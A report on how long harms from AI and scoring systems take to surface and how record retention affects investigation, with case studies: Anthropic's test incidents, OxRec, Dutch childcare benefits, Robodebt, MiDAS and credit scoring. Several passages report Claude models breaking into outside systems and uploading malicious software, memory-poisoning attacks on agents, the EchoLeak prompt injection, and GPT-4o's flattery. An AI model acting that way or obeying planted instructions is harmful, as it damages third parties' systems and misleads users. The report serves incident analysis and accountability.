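# How long harms from AI systems take to surface, and how long the records are kept

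## What counts as a harm surfacing and a record surviving

Organisations use AI systems, and simpler scoring algorithms, to decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment and to choose what people see online. They have also begun to let AI systems carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The resulting harms can take anywhere from minutes to years to come to light. Organisations usually delete the records that could explain a harm after a set time, so whether anyone can work out what went wrong depends a good deal on whether the harm surfaces before then.

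In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, broke into outside computer systems during a security test. Its developer, Anthropic, found out in August, more than six months later, from a transcript it still had. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, that transcript would have been gone by then.

### The dates in the life of a harm

Someone introduces a fault into a system, such as a bad rule or skewed training data. Later, the system harms its first victim, and someone may complain. Then a person in a position to act works out that the system is harming people, and why. The victims and the public learn of the harm. A court, regulator or researcher proves it, and in some cases the victims receive compensation. The order of these events can vary. A newspaper may publish the story before anyone understands the cause, and a company may pay a settlement without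 proof of harm.

A fault can exist in an AI system before it harms anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) separates a hazard, which is a dangerous condition inside a system, from the situation in which that system meets the outside world. The events that follow are either near misses or harm events. A faulty fraud-detection model that nobody has switched on is a hazard, but it has hurt no one. The fault may stay there for months while the record of how it was introduced gets older.

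The length of a delay depends on which two dates it is measured between. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a fairly full set of dates for three other break-ins by Claude models. The earliest happened in April 2026. The company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, identified all three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The delay was therefore one day from the start of the review to identification, six days from identification to publication, or about three months if counted from the earliest break-in. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing, so there was no first complaint to count from.

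Two intervals matter most for record-keeping. The *discovery delay* runs from the first harmful output or act until someone able to act on it recognises the harm and its cause. The *disclosure delay* runs from that recognition until the affected people or the public learn of the harm. In the April case, the discovery delay was about three months, and the disclosure delay was three days for the victims and six for everyone else. Records have to last through the discovery delay because nobody has a reason to save anything in particular until it ends. The organisation then knows what to keep, but the victims don't know until disclosure and may throw away their own letters and e-mails in the meantime.

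People can recognise a harm long before they recognise its cause. A man whose benefits stop knows at once that he has lost money, but he may take years to learn that an algorithm wrongly flagged him. Investigators may also come to understand the cause in stages. In July Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. In a fuller assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, the company concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness in the models also played a part. Discovery is best dated to 24 July, but the investigators still needed the transcripts for nearly seven more weeks.

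European law also sets its reporting deadline from when a harm is recognised. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, in the text the European Commission publishes, covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, the most heavily regulated class that the Act permits. The provider (the organisation that builds or supplies the system) must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), becomes aware of the incident. A provider that reports a four-year-old harm within a week of discovering it therefore meets the deadline.

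### Why the first date is often unclear

Measuring a discovery delay requires a starting date, and often there isn't a firm one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, reviews more than 750 incidents from this public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. It finds that some cover an ambiguous stretch of time or consist of a series of events that is hard to divide up. One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has no definite start because it is unclear precisely when the problematic components entered the decision process. It has no definite end either, given that many of the children went into foster care. The editors also have to choose between one entry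 for the whole affair and one for each family, which would give every family its own starting date.

Harms spread thinly across a population are even harder to date. Paeth and colleagues cite YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which allegedly showed election-fraud content disproportionately to the users most sceptical of the election's legitimacy. It is unclear whether any one of those viewers was directly harmed, and the first harm can't be dated without a first victim.

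*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out an order of preference for the date that editors must enter for each incident. Editors should use the date of the harmful event, then the earliest harm in an ongoing episode, then the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series. If none of those is known, they may use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report of harm, and as a last resort the publication date of the main source.

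This is a reasonable way to run a catalogue, but it can mislead anyone who uses the catalogue to measure delays. The fallback dates are close to the date of discovery or after it. An incident dated by its first public report will appear to have reached the public instantly, however long it really took. The incidents with no known start are also probably older and slower to surface, so the error is likely to make delays look shorter than they were. Right truncation, the bias from missing data on harms nobody has yet discovered, also makes delays look shorter.

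Official reporting may not show how long harms from AI systems take to surface. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew up a standard form for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards. Seven of its 29 fields are mandatory. The only date field, "date of first known occurrence", is optional. The form has no field for the date of discovery, so a government could adopt it unchanged, collect thousands of reports and still be unable to calculate the delay.

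### One-off and continuing harm

A *one-off harm* comes from a single act or output, such as when an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) deletes a company's database. A *continuing harm* repeats across many decisions or exposures until someone finds the fault, such as when a scoring rule wrongly refuses a few applicants every week.

A one-off harm usually has an exact date and a single set of records, which tends to survive completely or not at all. A continuing harm produces records for as long as it lasts. When someone finds the fault, the records of the latest cases are fresh but those of the earliest may be gone, so an investigator can often prove the fault and still be unable to help the people it hurt first. The surviving share is the fraction of the relevant records that still exists when the fault is found.

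The same event can be a one-off or part of a continuing harm, depending on who is looking. An autonomous vehicle crash is a one-off to the person in the car, but to the manufacturer it may be one more instance of a continuing harm. Paeth and colleagues describe separate accidents involving the same models of autonomous vehicle, with reports that often lack the technical detail needed to tell one cause from another.

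In a slow attack on an AI agent, the records that explain the harm can be much older than the harm itself. An attacker can plant false entries in an agent's memory, a little at a time, and wait. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises such a compromise. Suppose the attacker plants an instruction in January, the agent acts on it in September, and its owner notices in October. The discovery delay, counted from the agent's action, is one month, but the log entry that explains the attack is nine months old. Someone who compared only the discovery delay with the *retention period* (how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting it) would wrongly conclude that six months was ample.

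### What each kind of record can establish

A *log* is an automatic, timed record of what a system received, did and produced. Investigators use logs to reconstruct the sequence of events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a complete log for an AI agent as including the user's request, any web pages or other outside material, the model's written reasoning and the actions it took. One of the paper's examples is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that meant an e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public information doesn't show whether the underlying model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or identified them and complied anyway. The text of the e-mail and the model's written reasoning would help settle this, although such reasoning does not always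 match how a model reached its output.

A *decision record* is a much smaller, structured entry for one decision. It contains the inputs used, the output, the system version and what the human then decided. An official can use it to explain to a person why she got her result, and an auditor with many entries can compare how different groups fared. It is little help in identifying anything that went wrong before the system received the inputs.

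If the old *system version* is kept in working order, investigators can test what it would have done under different conditions. Anthropic did this with the incidents it had disclosed in July. Its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw, and observed what they did next. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public site, behaved much the same when given stronger signs that its surroundings were real, and abandoned that approach only when a message stated unambiguously that they were. Even a detailed log could not have shown this, because it records only what happened.

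*Technical documentation* describes a system's design, versions, data and tests, as distinct from the logs of its use. The history of changes is often the most useful part for investigating a harm, because an investigator can use it to date the fault. Ezell and colleagues recount how OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. Users' conversations were enough to show the flattery, but tracing its cause required knowing what the developers had changed.

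*Complaint and appeal files* are started by the people affected. They show when the organisation was first warned and what it learned from the warning, which matters when a court asks how soon it should have acted. They omit people who never complained, who may be most of those affected if the harm is hard to see.

### When a record helps

A record helps only if somebody made it, nobody has deleted it, and a person who knows to look for it can still read it.

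Organisations may not record the information needed to trace a harm. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's logging provisions do not prescribe fields for an agent's use of tools, its writes to memory or its handing of tasks to other agents, so a log may comply with the Act and still omit the relevant entry. Paeth and colleagues add that logs may cover too little of a system's activity, or that someone may destroy or corrupt them. A surviving log may also be unreadable if the key to an encrypted archive is lost or the only software that opened it is no longer available. People can also miss readable records by looking in the wrong place. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the ones containing the January break-in, and staff came across them while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

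A hypothetical case shows how these conditions combine. In November 2022 a bank updates its credit-scoring model, and the new version treats a blank "employer" field as unemployment. It causes the first wrong refusal in December. In January 2023 the bank refuses a loan to a self-employed woman who left the field blank, and she doesn't challenge the decision. In January 2026 she reads an article about credit algorithms and asks the bank why it turned her down. In March an analyst finds the rule, which is also in every later version of the model, and in June the bank writes to its customers. The discovery delay, from the first wrong refusal to the analyst's finding, is three years and three months. The disclosure delay, from that finding to the bank's letter, is three months.

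Suppose the bank keeps its records for these periods:

| Record | Retention period | State when she asks |
|---|---|---|
| Log of her application | 6 months | Gone since July 2023 |
| Decision record | 5 years | Exists until January 2028 |
| The 2022 model version | 1 year after its replacement in 2024 | Gone since 2025 |
| Technical documentation | 10 years | Exists |
| Complaint file | 5 years | Never made, as she had not complained |

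The analyst can see a blank field, a score just below the cut-off and a version number in the decision record. The documentation links that version to the new rule, and the bank's recent logs show that the same rule was applied to last month's applicants. That is enough to identify the cause. But the analyst can't tell whether the woman left the field empty or the bank's website dropped her answer, because only the original log could have shown that. The analyst also can't score her again with the field filled in, because the old model no longer exists. The bank can list everyone whose application the rule affected, but it can't tell which of them would otherwise have got their loans.

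If the bank had kept decision records for two years instead of five, the analyst could have proved the fault just as easily from last month's applications, but the bank would have had no record of the woman's own case.

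## Errors repeated for years in welfare and probation algorithms

Some government agencies have run faulty algorithms for years on very large numbers of people. Like the invented bank, several could show in the end that a rule was wrong, but not how it had affected a particular person. Others received early warnings but kept using the algorithms.

### OxRec

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, including how likely those people are to reoffend. From 2018 until February 2026, officers had to use a tool called OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) when estimating that likelihood. They used it about 44,000 times a year.

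An officer enters 13 characteristics, including age, sex, work, drug misuse and a score for the person's neighbourhood. The software adds up a weight for each answer and puts the total into a formula to estimate the probability that the person will reoffend within one or two years. For general reoffending, it classes a probability under 30% as low risk and one above 50% as high. For violent reoffending, the thresholds are 10% and 30%.

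Researchers at the University of Oxford had derived the weights from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch launch, they tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch cases and found that it greatly overestimated reoffending. They scaled everyone's predicted risk down by the same factor but did not retrain the model on Dutch data.

The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the software in 2025. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), it describes three programming errors, all present since 2018. The most serious error swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, so prisoners' risk came out too low and everyone else's too high. The second treated people imprisoned for less than six months as non-prisoners, which the swap happened to cancel out. The third was a wrong weight for drug misuse,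 0.512 instead of 0.571. Officers also had no way to enter a severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the software calculated everybody's risk as if they had none.

The first public objection came in 2020 from Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, who argued that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity and lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister told parliament that it selected on socio-economic status. The inspectors found that the service had done nothing since then to measure or prevent discrimination.

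Nobody seems to have noticed the swapped formulas until the inspectors read the code. The developers had published the correct formulas, so a hand calculation for one prisoner should have revealed the problem, but the service did not have adequate software tests. The inspectors could date the errors to 2018 because the service still had the program's version history and its original design document. A log kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would not have shown when the errors began.

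The inspectorate gave the probation organisations its provisional findings in July 2025 and published its report on 12 February 2026. The errors therefore took about seven years to discover and about seven more months to disclose. The service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025 but kept using OxRec until the day of publication. At the usual rate, officers would have made about 25,000 more assessments in those seven months, some before the correction.

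To estimate the damage, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it. For general reoffending, the two risk categories differed in about 21% of combinations, and the software's category was too low about twice as often as too high. For violent reoffending, the categories differed in about 6%.

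The simulation behind the 21% figure counted each combination once, although some combinations are common among real people and others hardly occur. The share of people who got the wrong category could therefore be well above or below 21%, and multiplying 21% by 44,000 would not give a reliable number of victims. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), mentions wrong assessments in about a quarter of recommendations, and DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system was wrong 20% of the time. Both figures are easy to misread as the share of people affected.

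The errors' effect on sentences is even harder to determine. In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary, a junior minister, told parliament that it was impossible to establish whether probation officers had given different advice because of the errors, let alone whether courts had decided differently. He said this was because advice always rests on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. When a member of parliament then asked how many violent offenders had been released early, the next state secretary gave the same answer in *Het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026).

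The order in which officers worked makes it hard to know what a particular officer would have advised without the error. An officer gathered information, filled in OxRec and saw the percentage and category, and the software then asked at once for a final judgement. The inspectors describe no step at which the officer had to commit to an overall judgement before seeing the score. In 2023 and 2024 the final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, but a match could mean that the officer deferred to the score or would have reached the same view anyway. Some officers told the inspectors that OxRec could settle a doubtful case. Working out what an officer would have advised would require a record of what she thought before seeing the score, and keeping files for longer doesn't help if nobody made one.

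The state secretary's answer leaves other questions open, though. If the service still has the answers officers entered, it could run them through the corrected formulas and list the people who got the wrong category. The inspectors did not do this. A statistician could also estimate how much the categories swayed officers in general. People with risks of 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but OxRec labels the first low and the second medium. If officers' final judgements jump at that threshold, the size of the jump indicates how much the label matters. This wouldn't show whether the advice about any one prisoner would have been different, but it would give parliament an estimate of the overall effect instead of the answer that nothing can be known.

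### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its missing files

The Dutch tax administration's benefits office, Toeslagen, began using a risk model for childcare benefit in 2013. The model scored each application on how likely it was to contain errors, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. If they decided something was wrong, the office could stop the benefit and demand years of payments back. The model was only part of the cause of the harm, as staff also investigated whole childcare agencies as suspected fraud rings and stopped the benefits of the agencies' clients as a group.

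Parents were the first to object, and many went to court. In November 2019 the government sent parliament a list of 15,085 childcare benefit appeals, and parents had withdrawn 4,468 of them. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, suspected that the office often gave in just before a hearing to avoid an unfavourable precedent, which could have been checked against the appeal files.

In August 2017, four years after the model was introduced, the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that the office's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee published its findings on the whole affair that December, and the government resigned in January 2021.

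By then the office no longer had thousands of its appeal files. *De vernietigde dossiers* (Snels and Van Huffelen, 2020) reports that archivists destroyed 8,938 files: 144 in 2014, 1,707 in early 2019 and 7,087 between January and April 2020. The tax administration had signed the order for the last batch on 5 November 2019, more than two years after the ombudsman's report. The appeals were about benefits in general. When the state secretary answered parliament in September 2020, officials did not yet know which people or years the files concerned.

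The law already required the benefits office to keep these appeal files for much longer. *De informatiehuishouding van Toeslagen* (2021), a report by the government's archive inspectorate (Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed), traces the error. The benefits office at first had no retention schedule of its own, so its paper files were stored under the tax side's rules. In 2012 the tax side set a seven-year period for appeal files. In 2015 the benefits office got its own schedule, which required it to keep appeal files until 12 years after the person stopped receiving the benefit, including files going back to 2004. Staff updated the digital archive but overlooked the paper files. In 2018 someone applied the seven-year period to the entire mixed store.

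Several checks then failed. The storage service's register showed that some files came from the benefits office, but the service labelled them as tax files on its destruction lists. The records department normally warned an office before destroying its papers, but it did not warn the benefits office because it did not know it was holding any of that office's appeal files.

Officials discovered the loss in June 2020, when a colleague working on compensation asked for a file from 2012. Nobody could find out who had originally put the benefits files under the tax rules, because the archive department responsible had disappeared in a merger in 2011, according to internal notes in *Voortijdige vernietiging beroepsdossiers* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020). *De illegale vernietiging van archieven bij de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (Omtzigt and Van Huffelen, 2020) reports the government's view that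 there was no sign of deliberate destruction. The ministry's lawyers had reached a similar conclusion in *Strafrechtelijke gevolgen vernietigen dossiers* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020), relying on facts supplied by the benefits office itself.

The tax administration stopped destroying paper archives altogether, and the state secretary promised to consult parliament before resuming. By then, 8,938 of the roughly 10,000 appeal files stored between 2009 and 2014 had already been destroyed. Nearly all of the 1,081 that remained were from 2009.

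How much the loss mattered is disputed. According to the ministry's notes of July 2020, the office could still retrieve parents' applications and its own decisions, but it could not fully reconstruct the files because it had kept its written defences and most of its correspondence with the courts only on paper. The body handling compensation reported in December 2020 that missing appeal files were causing no bottlenecks. Compensation depended mainly on how the office had treated a parent before the appeal, and records of that stage had survived. This is plausible, although the government was assessing the effects of its own mistake. The loss probably mattered more to anyone who wanted to know how the office had behaved in court.

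The state secretary promised that parents with missing files would always get the "benefit of the doubt". Her officials interpreted this more narrowly, proposing a lower standard of proof for parents whose evidence the office had destroyed, provided that the claim fitted the remaining records. They did not want to pay every claim that the office couldn't disprove, even where no other information about the parent had survived.

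Even the surviving records were hard to use. The archive inspectorate found that staff might have to search at least 11 places for information about one parent, and compiling a complete file took about 400 hours at first.

An even larger store turned up later. In 2019 the tax administration had moved old files into a closed "data vault", partly to comply with privacy law and partly to avoid destroying anything it was required to keep. The accountancy firm BDO (2026), which investigated the vault for the finance ministry, reports that it contained about 64 million files. Software had selected them by criteria such as age, without anyone reading them, and left a small web page in each old location with a link for requesting the file. Staff were supposed to sort the files later but did so only to a limited extent.

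Between 2021 and 2024 a parliamentary inquiry examined the government's anti-fraud policy, including its treatment of these parents. Tax officials searched their systems for relevant Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents. The files in the vault had been replaced by web pages, so the search missed them. Employees asked more than once whether anyone was searching the vault, and BDO found no record of an answer. The officials also left out a store of e-mails and files belonging to 1,020 employees, which the administration had set aside in May 2020 to prevent their deletion.

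In late 2025, officials found that the inquiry had not received some documents it should have had. The state secretaries have since said they regret not telling parliament sooner. According to Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026), a lawyer for hundreds of parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint in August 2026, accusing civil servants of withholding or misappropriating evidence. Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026) reports that one state secretary declined to file his own complaint while it was unclear whether anyone had withheld documents on purpose. The administration had deleted nothing from the vault in the seven years since its creation, but the inquiry that could have used the records was over.

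### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by assuming that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, bases most payments on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's figures showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had told Centrelink.

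In a hypothetical case, a casual worker is on one employer's books all year but gets shifts only in the first half. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. For the other 13 she earns nothing, reports this truthfully, and receives A$550 a fortnight in benefits. Under a simplified version of the real rules, she loses 60 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$100.

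| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the scheme assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit the scheme thought she was due | None claimed | A$10 |

The scheme averages her yearly earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. At that income, each payment should have been reduced by 60% of A$900, or A$540. The scheme therefore calculates a debt of 13 times A$540, or A$7,020, although she owes nothing. Centrelink could add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the bill to A$7,722. Averaging gives the right answer if someone's income is steady, but people who move on and off benefits often have uneven incomes.

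Government lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging income in this way was not consistent with social security law, according to the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget. Staff tried the method by hand that year, and Centrelink automated it in 2016. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of his rulings.

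In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, agreed to court orders declaring one such debt invalid. In May 2020, it announced refunds of A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. The Royal Commission's report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The definition of discovery delay does not fit the scheme well. The delay was zero if the lawyers' advice of 2014 counts as recognition by someone able to act, because the government had the explanation before it sent the first letter. It was more than four years if the delay lasted until the government accepted the explanation.

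People had to defend themselves with their own records. Someone who received a letter could enter her real fortnightly earnings and support them with payslips or bank statements. If she did not, Centrelink usually relied on the average. Centrelink had advised people to keep their payslips for six months, but the scheme examined earnings from as far back as July 2010. A woman asked in late 2016 about a payslip from July 2010 needed a document more than six years old, which under that advice she could have thrown away in early 2011. Australian employers have to keep pay records for seven years, so her employer might still have had a copy, if the business still existed and was willing to look.

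Missing payslips left people paying debts they did not owe, but the payslips mattered much less once the government gave up on the debts. Every debt based only on income averaging was unlawful, whatever the person had actually earned. The government could therefore calculate refunds from its own record of how it had raised each debt, and people did not have to find payslips from years such as 2010.

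### MiDAS and the six-month clock

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraud. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and flagged differences. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread earnings over fortnights. The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the agency could collect by taking tax refunds and wages.

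Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, so some first learned they were accused of fraud when their money was taken. Claimants and their lawyers objected, and a group of them sued in federal court in April 2015. Later that year, the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. It then reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in about 93% of them. That figure covers only the fully automated decisions, though it is often quoted as the system's overall error rate. The agency's fraud findings were wrong less often when an employee had taken part.

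The agency still had the files it needed for this review, but many claimants ran out of time to sue. Anyone seeking damages from the state of Michigan for an injury to person or property had to file a claim or a notice within six months of the event that gave rise to the claim. In September 2015 Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the agency had seized, sued on behalf of a proposed class of claimants, and the parties disagreed about which event had started the six-month period.

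The agency argued that the six-month limit ran from the notice of the fraud decision, which would have made the case too late. Michigan's Court of Appeals agreed. In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. It held that the claimants had suffered no loss until the agency took their money, so the six months ran from the first seizure. Only two of the three named claimants had sued in time. In July 2022 the same court ruled that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution, and that October the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

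The ruling helped people who had missed a notice but would almost certainly notice a seizure. The deadline still ran from the seizure, even if the claimant learned only later why she had lost the money. Someone whose refund the agency took in March 2014 had until September 2014 to give notice of a claim. After that she could no longer use the evidence to sue, even though it still existed. Her deadline passed a year before the agency stopped the automated decisions, and longer still before it announced that nearly all of them were wrong.

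### Undiscovered and ignored harm

The swapped formulas in OxRec are the clearest example here of a harm that nobody had discovered. Neither the prisoners nor the officers who read their risk scores could tell that the scores came from the wrong formula, so there were no complaints to follow up. The inspectors could date the fault only because the service had kept seven years of version history, though it had no particular reason to think anyone would need it.

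Dutch student grants are a less clear-cut case. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those living near their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but it selected students with a migration background disproportionately often. A student who received a home visit could not see this pattern, but lawyers noticed that nearly all the students they represented had a migration background. Journalists published the pattern in June 2023, and the government apologised in March 2024. DUO did not record students' ethnic background, so researchers needed figures from the national statistics office to measure the disparity.

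In other cases, officials were warned but did not act. Robodebt's lawyers warned them before the scheme began. At the Dutch benefits office, an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, wrote in March 2017 that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. She later became one of the two state secretaries who had to explain the data vault. OxRec had both kinds of problem, since the faults in its formulas went undiscovered and Van Dijck's objection to the neighbourhood score went unheeded for five years.

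The two aren't always easy to distinguish. An agency that receives thousands of appeals has some reason to suspect a common cause, even if no single appeal identifies one. A warning can also concern a different problem from the actual error. If the probation service had taken Van Dijck seriously in 2020 and examined its software, it might have found the swapped formulas by accident.

Longer retention periods help with undiscovered harm, because nobody can know in advance which records will be needed, but they don't make officials act on a warning. The Australian government did not need older payslips to learn that income averaging was unlawful, and keeping appeal records for another five years would not have made the Dutch benefits office act on its own lawyer's warning.

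An ordinary retention period can run out while officials ignore a warning, as happened with the Dutch appeal files. Officials can prevent this with a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records, issued as soon as a serious warning arrives. If the benefits office had imposed one when the ombudsman reported in August 2017, and had made sure that it covered the paper store, it would have saved 8,794 of the 8,938 files. In 2019, nobody had reason to impose a similar hold on OxRec's records, because nobody yet knew that anything was wrong.

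The distinction also affects how to read the delays. Only the seven years for OxRec show how long a fault can remain hidden, which matters when choosing a retention period. The four years for Robodebt show how long a government can persist with a method after its own lawyers have advised against it, and a retention period can't be based on that.

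## Unequal outcomes in credit scoring that show only in aggregate

Lawyers spotted the pattern in the Dutch student-grant checks because they represented many of the students. Loan applicants rarely have someone who represents many of them. A lender's scoring model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, and the lender refuses those who score below a cut-off. Applicants learn their own result and usually the main reasons for it, but not how anyone else fared.

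Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 57% of women with similar finances. Of every 100 women who apply, it refuses 43. At the men's rate it would have refused 40, so about three women have lost a loan because of the gap. Nothing in their refusal letters distinguishes them from the other 40, and the lender couldn't identify them either. Only someone with the records of many applicants can detect the gap.

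### How long a gap takes to detect

Even with the records, a small gap takes time to detect because chance can hide it. Suppose a hypothetical lender receives 100 applications a month from men and 100 from women, and approves them at the rates above. In a typical month, chance alone would move the difference between the two approval rates by about seven percentage points up or down, more than twice the real gap. Women would have the higher approval rate in about three months out of ten.

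A statistician gets around this by waiting for more applicants. How many she needs depends on the mistakes she will tolerate. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance, known as the power of the test, of detecting one that does. The number of applicants she needs in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

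p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 60% and 57%, the part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2451, or 0.4851, and the squared gap is 0.0009. That makes n about 4,230 applicants in each group. If each group has 100 applicants a month, the lender needs about 42 months of data.

If the lender has far more male than female applicants, it can estimate the men's approval rate almost exactly, so the men's term in the brackets is close to zero. It then needs only about 2,140 female applicants, which takes 21 months.

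The size of the gap matters much more, because the formula divides by its square. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait:

| Approval rates | Applicants needed in each group | Time at 100 a month in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 4 months |
| 60% and 54% | 1,065 | 11 months |
| 60% and 57% | 4,230 | 42 months |
| 60% and 59% | 37,820 | 31½ years |

By the time the lender in the third row has enough data, the gap has cost about 127 women a loan.

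These figures are illustrative, and most of their simplifications make the wait look too short. They are calculated as if counting began on the day the fault appeared and the men and women had similar finances. A real analyst has to adjust for income, debts and payment history before she can attribute a gap to the lender. If she runs the test every month and stops at the first alarm, she will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time, and the stricter threshold that corrects for this requires more applicants. Even after the full 42 months, one lender in five with this gap would fail to detect it.

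### How long US lenders must keep the files

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, implements the Act through rules called Regulation B. Under its *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender must keep a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the result. It must also keep any other recorded information it used to evaluate her, the reasons it gave for a refusal, and any written complaint of discrimination she sent. In the EU, banks keep AI logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires.

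The period is shorter for business loans. A lender must keep most business applications for 12 months, but for only 60 days if the applicant had revenues of more than US$1 million in the previous year. If such a firm asks in writing within those 60 days for the lender's reasons or for the records to be kept, the lender must keep the records for 12 months.

If a lender learns that the US Attorney General or an agency that enforces the Act is investigating it, or is served with an applicant's lawsuit, it must keep its files for longer, until the matter is over. This works as a legal hold, but it can begin only after someone suspects discrimination.

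The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, the official guidance on the rule, also allows a lender whose system decides mechanically, using only the items entered into it, to keep those items and discard the rest of the application. The remaining data suit a statistician comparing thousands of outcomes, but they would not have helped the analyst at the invented bank, who needed the original log of the woman's application. The rule's list of records also doesn't mention the scoring model or its version.

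The lender with 100 applicants a month in each group has files on 2,500 men and 2,500 women after 25 months. A test on that many people has only about a 58% chance of detecting the three-point gap. Waiting longer does not enlarge the sample if the lender deletes the oldest month of files whenever it adds a new one, so it never has all 42 months of records that the calculation requires.

After deleting the application files, the lender could keep monthly totals of applications and approvals for men and women. These totals would contain no personal details and take up almost no space. An analyst could use them to find a gap in approval rates, but she could not check whether the men and women had similar incomes and debts, so she could not tell whether the lender had a legitimate reason for the gap.

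The Act gives an applicant five years from the violation to sue. If a federal enforcement agency brings its own case within that time, victims can sue within a year of the start of that case. Until 2010 the ordinary limit was two years, about a month less than the 25 months for which lenders must keep files. Congress then raised the limit to five years but left the retention period unchanged. If a lender refused an applicant in January 2023, she can therefore sue until January 2028, although the lender could lawfully have deleted her file in February 2025.

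The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the companies that compile people's credit histories. A person must sue under it within two years of discovering a violation and within five years of the violation itself. EU law on defective products has a similar structure with longer periods. Because the two-year period starts at discovery, it is fairer to someone who had no way of knowing about an error than a period that starts with the error, but it does not help if the error takes more than five years to surface.

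### Earnest's student loans

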